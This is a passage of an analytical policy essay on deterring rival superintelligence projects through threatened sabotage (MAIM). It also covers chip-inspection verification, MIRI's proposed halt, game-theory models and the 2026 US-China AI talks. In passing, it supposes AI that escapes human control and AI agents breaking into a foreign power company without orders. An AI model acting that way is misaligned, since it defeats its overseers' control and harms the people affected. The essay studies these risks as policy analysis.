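AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, likewise finds reliable observation harder than the proposal acknowledges. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers also disagreed about red lines, meaning limits set by developers or governments on automated research. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it corresponds to the risk of an intelligence explosion. Another called such lines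 "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that warning. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks. If talks failed, early sabotage would show that a rival had gone too far.

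A vague red line can deter, as in Delaney's example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. However, NATO can see the aircraft on radar, and the example doesn't address how a vague red line would work for AI activity that is hard to see.

The reply only partly resolves the circular argument about inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, so spies might learn enough to make the first threats credible. But those threats would give the labs another reason to improve security, and if they did so before agreeing to inspections, their rivals would see less.

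Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than software, and such a limit would serve part of the same purpose as the enrichment limits in the 2015 Iran deal. But it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines with wider safety margins, and say that transparency would help enforce them.

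### Whether the threat is credible

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country threatened with sabotage can deter it. The United States suggested in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous for China. Its leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

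Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague threats work. But if such a warning discourages China from attacking the power grid, it should also discourage China from carrying out the larger cyberattacks included in MAIM's escalation ladder. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney accepts that a state could plausibly protect its AI project by threatening all-out retaliation, but calls this destabilising.

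Covert sabotage is more credible because the attacker has a chance of avoiding blame. Wildeford and Delaney see the difficulty of attribution as a weakness of MAIM, since nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a company may hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to sabotage, even if it can't tell who would do it. This is a good answer about the risk to the project. But deniable sabotage makes a poor warning, so the answer fits badly with their idea that early sabotage can convey one.

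### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make it suffer even if it succeeds. Abecassis describes sabotage of an AI project as denial, but expects it only to delay the project. The threat of a delay may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. The attacker could strengthen the threat by adding punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but this would increase the risk of a wider war.

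Mazarr doubts that even open attacks would be enough, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In the model of strikes on compute, an attacker has to hit only several dozen targets, but destroying data centres alone causes little delay. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

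*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises another problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about the most it would lose by ignoring the threat. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A threat of sabotage is much more useful alongside an acceptable offer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leading state and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage would do no damage beyond ending the project, continuing is worthwhile whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If sabotage would also do 20 in other damage, the threat works only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 83 percent. If the leading state could instead stop in exchange for a deal worth 40, in which its rival stopped too, the threat would work at anything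 above 50 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a rival from building superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage if it starts a recursion might choose a slower and safer method. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it refused both talks and inspections while strengthening its defences, other states would have ample evidence that it was belligerent and could consider sterner measures.

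The part about slower methods is a reasonable answer to the claim that a threat must stop a project to be useful. It also sets a more modest aim than preventing a bid for dominance. The inference about hostile intentions is weaker, because a company that has just been sabotaged would strengthen its defences whether or not its government wanted to dominate anyone. Its rival might then treat an ordinary precaution as a reason to attack again.

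### Whether the doctrine would encourage preventive war

Rehman and colleagues warn that under MAIM, governments would threaten war over conditions that nobody could clearly identify. Each side would watch the other's AI programme with near-paranoid attention, and a misunderstanding could lead to an attack on a project nowhere near superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues call the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and also object that threatening to sabotage a rival's research is unilateral and coercive.

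Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, the coercive act is seeking total dominance, which can even be an act of war, and sabotage is self-defence. They also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

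Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage reduces the pressure on rival states to attack early, provided that they trust their intelligence services to warn them in time. A state that expects to be able to sabotage its rival next month can wait for better evidence. If it knows that the rival will soon finish moving its project underground, it has a reason to attack now.

But adopting MAIM could make the danger worse. To keep the threat believable, each government would probably want secret access to the other's data centres and power supplies, and its rival could mistake that access for preparation to strike first. Calling the pursuit of superintelligence an act of war adds to the danger, because China and the United States could each apply that label to the other's leading project while describing their own as defensive.

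The reply therefore answers the charge that MAIM invented the risk of preventive war, but it does not show that an official doctrine of sabotage would reduce that risk. The effect would depend on whether rivals agreed on escalation ladders and inspections before they started making threats, and the threats could easily come first.

### Delaney's version of the argument

In his essay for IAPS, Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three premises. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

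| Premise | Probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive, and Chinese leaders may not take the forecast seriously |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation, expect to catch up, or see no clear moment to act |
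| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or continue at protected sites |

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent.

Delaney is least sure of the second and third premises, giving each a 60 percent chance. If either were certain, the total would rise to 42 percent, compared with 36 percent if the first were certain. The second premise looks the most vulnerable because it requires both that China is willing to attack and that its attacks work well enough. If each condition had a 60 percent chance, the premise would have only a 36 percent chance and the total would fall to about 15 percent. Delaney's discussion of this premise is mostly about willingness, but strikes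 on data centres had weak results in the compute model, which is a reason to go below 60 percent.

Although he does not say so, his figures also imply a worrying chance, about 17 percent, that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This is two-fifths of the 42 percent chance of an effective attack. It includes cases in which the United States retaliates, but it is not the probability of a world war, because the United States might instead continue its work elsewhere.

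The 25 percent could also underestimate how often fear of sabotage would restrain the United States. Delaney notes that Washington might decide not to race, or at least not visibly, if it expected China to attack and expected to give in. The threat would then have worked without an attack, but the second premise would be false because China never attacked, so the case would count as a failure in the calculation.

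His premises also don't fully support his conclusion that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The second premise requires a delay of only six months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. Unless the United States also agreed to stop, it could still finish first.

Delaney considers the normative claim separately, by comparing three outcomes. Sabotage could lead to nuclear war, or to a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers time to make superintelligence safe. Or China might never attack, leaving the United States to race ahead alone. He doesn't rank these outcomes, because people disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and they differ in how much they would mind sharing the future with China.

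To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that MAIM would always lead to either a slowdown or a nuclear war, and that a slowdown would raise the chance of making superintelligence safe from 50 to 70 percent. Suppose also that a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control of AI. MAIM would then be better than an American race if its chance of causing nuclear war was below about 29 percent. If a slowdown would raise the chance of safety only to 55 percent, that threshold would fall to about 9 percent.

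### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Work published in 2026 has mostly moved away from the idea that AI projects should stay easy to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. The proposal is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

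Mazarr also recommends promising restraint and dispersing, hiding and protecting AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He finds that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect such a moment. If he is right, a state that falls behind has time to adjust, and the attacks MAIM relies on would be dangerous and unnecessary.

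These recommendations contradict MAIM. An American government that followed RAND's advice would scatter and protect its data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Which approach is safer depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect from American AI. If they expect only gradual advantages, stronger defences give them one more reason not to attack. But they may want to attack before the defences are finished if they think AI will soon give the United States decisive power.

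Dispersing data centres now, while neither government seems to expect sudden dominance, could reduce this danger because it would look like ordinary protection against accidents, hackers and drones like those that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. The same work would look much more like preparation for a bid for dominance if it began in a crisis, just after a company had automated its research.

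## Agreements and assurances that could remove the reason to attack

Stronger defences make an attack less likely to work, but a state that is falling behind would still fear what the leading state might do with its power. Governments could reduce that fear by limiting what any state builds, so that the shift in power never happens. Alternatively, the leading state could go ahead but reassure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

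These remedies address different parts of the commitment problem. In the earlier example of preventive war, attacking was worth 0.40 to the trailing state, while waiting was worth at most 0.235 if the shift in power was certain. A limit that prevented the shift would raise the value of waiting to 0.64. An assurance doesn't prevent the shift, but it improves what the trailing state can expect afterwards. If the leader promises to keep dividing the prize evenly, waiting is better than attacking when the trailing state sees more than a 52 percent chance that the leader will keep its word. If the trailing state expects that a leader who broke the promise would dictate terms, it needs to be 67 percent sure.

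In theory, an agreement to limit AI development is more reliable than a leader's promise to use superintelligence kindly, provided that outsiders can tell whether a state is keeping to the limit. A government could break either commitment, but if it agreed to stop and then built in secret, its rivals might catch it while they were still strong enough to respond, whereas a leader who already had superintelligence could break the promise once nobody could object.

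### What a verified halt would involve

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and ban research leading towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's AI applications. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

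The second threshold is so low because a larger hidden cluster could reach the training limit quickly. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed (about 4 × 10^14 operations a second each) would need about five years. A thousand would need a month, and Huawei's Horinger site, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in under nine hours. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips at a large site were doing, as well as how many there were.

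Counting new chips is easier than checking how they are used, because so few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. To make use checkable too, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. The owner would have to explain how it produced those weights, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to test the explanation. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 1 percent of a site's chips, checking 300 at random would catch at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

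Random checks can't find chips that inspectors don't know about, such as those smuggled into China. Inspectors would need a far more accurate count of these chips than Epoch AI's rough estimate for a limit of 16 to be of much use.

Research is even harder to monitor. If better methods tripled the efficiency of training each year, then after two years a run within the limit could achieve what takes nine times as much computing today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues want to stop this research through legal bans and several kinds of verification. Interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers could help, but a good idea can fit on a few sheets of paper. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

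### MIRI's comparison of four regimes

Governments could prepare for a halt without agreeing to one. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, institutions and technical controls an "Off Switch" and want states to build it now. If states later used it, frontier development would stop until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades. The next table shows how Barnett and Scher rated this approach and three others in 2025.

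| Regime | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful values or rule locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who think that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. A reader who doubts this might lower several ratings in the second column but would still have to consider the high risk of war in two of the four regimes.

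An Off Switch could be especially useful in a crisis. A government that saw signs of a rival's intelligence explosion could demand that both sides halt while inspectors investigated. That would give leaders an option short of a strike, as the naval blockade of Cuba did for Kennedy in 1962. But the low rating for war makes most sense if all the major powers have joined. If one refused, the others would have to decide how far to go to stop it.

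### Air strikes as treaty enforcement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. An open letter had just proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Under Yudkowsky's plan, states would track every specialised chip sold, and the limit on the size of training runs would fall as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of such chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

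People have often quoted Yudkowsky's phrase about air strikes without mentioning the treaty. He later explained that he meant force by states, under rules announced in advance so that any country could avoid it, and that he opposed violence by individuals. His argument rests on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. If that is right, a nuclear war that left survivors would be a smaller disaster. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues also allows force as a last resort, after diplomatic and economic pressure.

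The main objection is that enforcing the ban against a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. The countries best able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders did not share Yudkowsky's view of the danger, they would see the bombing of a Chinese data centre as an ordinary attack and might retaliate as they would for any other. A country that never signed the treaty would also not be breaking a promise by ignoring the ban. The UN Security Council could not authorise force against any of its five permanent members, a limit that also applies to enforcing nuclear nonproliferation.

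The threat of air strikes would be more believable against a small state, but export controls could probably keep a small state from getting enough chips. A treaty would therefore most need enforcing against larger states, where the threat is least believable.

If the United States or China cheated on an agreement, the other would be more likely to stop complying too than to attack. China would have good reason to fear this, because American companies are several months ahead and have far more compute. The United States would have less to fear from a Chinese withdrawal. Responding this way avoids an attack, but it restarts the race, which is the outcome Yudkowsky most wants to prevent.

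### Why AI is difficult to control by treaty

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look very closely to detect cheating, because AI's civilian and military uses are often identical. But AI is so widely used in armed forces and economies that such close inspection would expose valuable secrets, so governments would refuse it. Nuclear arms control is easier because nuclear facilities are visible and serve a narrower range of purposes.

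MIRI's proposal would ban everyone from training very large models for any purpose, so inspectors would not need to decide whether a model is military. They would still need access to the most commercially sensitive buildings in both countries.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable by agreeing on standards for it, such as special hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety procedures. Companies that joined could charge governments more, get public help with the costs and keep access to markets that shut out non-members.

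A cartel like this could ease some fears about weapons but would do little about the fear that leads to preventive attack. China's worst case is an American company whose AI improves itself until it can design almost anything. That AI could begin as a civilian product that met every standard. The cartel might also exclude Russia, whose companies have little to offer it.

Past technology agreements are another reason for doubt. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes AGI with information technologies such as radio and the internet. States coordinate radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, but they have agreed only to confidence-building measures and non-binding restraints on cyberwarfare, and to nothing on automation. Binding treaties have mostly covered things such as nuclear and chemical weapons, whose numbers, tests or use other countries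 can observe. Dumbacher expects any agreements on AGI to resemble the weaker ones on information technologies.

The comparison is persuasive for software but less so for chips, which are physical objects that a handful of companies make and that inspectors could count. A treaty on chips would resemble controls on uranium more than an agreement on hacking, although chips, unlike enriched uranium, are also used by hospitals and banks.

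### When shared danger makes cooperation rational

Even a verifiable agreement is possible only if both governments want it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. The two states end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

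Root then adds AGI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which often help players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Here they don't, perhaps because a state could win so decisively that its victim never gets to punish it. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when including dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control.

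An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Each state either holds back or cheats by racing in secret. In the last column, cheating by either side creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 2.

| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state, no shared danger | Payoff with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first cheats | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
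| Both cheat | 2 | 0 |
| Only the second cheats | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared danger of catastrophe, the first state always gains by cheating. With that danger, it does best to hold back if its rival does, but to cheat if its rival cheats, because the catastrophe may then happen anyway. Holding back becomes the better choice once the state is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will do the same. That threshold falls to one-third if the expected loss from catastrophe is 3. If the expected loss is below 1, the state gains by cheating even when its rival is certain to hold back.

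Inspections can therefore give both governments enough confidence to make an agreement, but only if they already believe the danger is serious. In another game model, which RAND summarised in a December 2025 newsletter, cooperation likewise becomes possible if Washington and Beijing decide that the risks of faster development outweigh the advantage of being first. Washington has presumably not decided this, since the US president has called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy".

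### Pledges of restraint and the Rideout strategy

If governments will not limit AI, they can still try to make a rival's progress less frightening. Mueller's essay, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's, lists reassurance, defence and the threat of retaliation as three ways to prevent an attack. For example, a leading state might share technology with its rivals or let them see more of its work, so that they would have more to lose by attacking.

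Mazarr's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that Washington make the pledge official doctrine. It also recommends that the two countries work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and that the United States avoid using its new abilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.

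The pledge could ease Chinese fears about an American lead. China is the state more likely to feel threatened by the other's lead, and IAPS points out that a leader could use superintelligence to interfere with its rivals' AI development and so make a small lead permanent. If China believed an American pledge, it would believe that it could still catch up. The pledge would also cover the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely, in which a state attacks to protect its monopoly on AGI. Washington could not credibly make such a pledge while its officials were choosing Chinese data centres to bomb, as Stokes wants them to.

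Mazarr admits there is too little trust for pledges to work alone. He would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. This means protecting data centres and preparing the whole society for cyberattacks and other disasters, including by practising how to run essential services when computers fail. The United States would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

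Mazarr wants the United States to avoid giving up a significant lead to anyone, but Chinese officials could reasonably want the same for China. Each side's investment would then look to the other like an attempt to pull ahead. Resilience causes less trouble because both countries can have it at once. Chinese leaders would also not need to believe American promises if China's nuclear forces and data centres could survive the worst that American AI might do. The United States therefore has some reason to welcome Chinese precautions that it might be tempted to undermine.

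The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller relies less on promises. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to the new military uses of AI that its rivals invent. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. An anonymous online critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), describes plans for a Strategic AI Response Agency and a national intelligence centre that would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

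Both strategies work best if power shifts slowly. Mazarr openly assumes slow, uneven progress. Even where superintelligence does well, he expects real advantages to take years, because scientists still have to test discoveries and factories still have to make things. On this view, the more pressing dangers are separate disasters, such as an engineered disease or an AI that causes harm on its own, and bombing a rival would prevent few of them. Rideout is meant to work however AGI develops, but it too needs time to turn a warning into a working countermeasure. The critique calls this Rideout's greatest weakness, since a self-improving AI might advance faster than anyone could respond.

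IAPS argues, on the opposing side, that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI automated AI research, because chip production and algorithms both have room to improve by many orders of magnitude. In that case, resilience would still make an attack on the leader less likely to succeed, but it would do little to reassure the trailing state. Only a limit agreed beforehand, or nuclear forces that superintelligence could not defeat, would reassure it.

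### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026 without publicly agreeing to any limit on what either country builds. In Beijing in May they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In the main earlier agreement, from 2024, Xi and President Biden said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

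At their second summit, in Washington in September, the two presidents set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications could matter more than the AI channel if a strike on a data centre looked like the start of a larger war.

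Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a modest first step towards verification, since governments cannot enforce a limit on abilities they measure differently. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

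The incident channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. Beijing might not believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear whether a company would have to report that it had fully automated its AI research.

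Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control. A firm agreement of this kind could lower the risk of an accidental war, but it would not reassure a government that feared how American leaders might choose to use AI that was fully under their control.

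BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no details. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that neither side announced a breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the talks, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

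Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the three countries' first joint summit. They issued a "Declaration Toward Peace" that analysts called vague, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Russia is not part of the AI dialogue, but it might be the easiest of the three to persuade to accept a halt, because it has no frontier project to give up and a halt would protect it from an American or Chinese monopoly.
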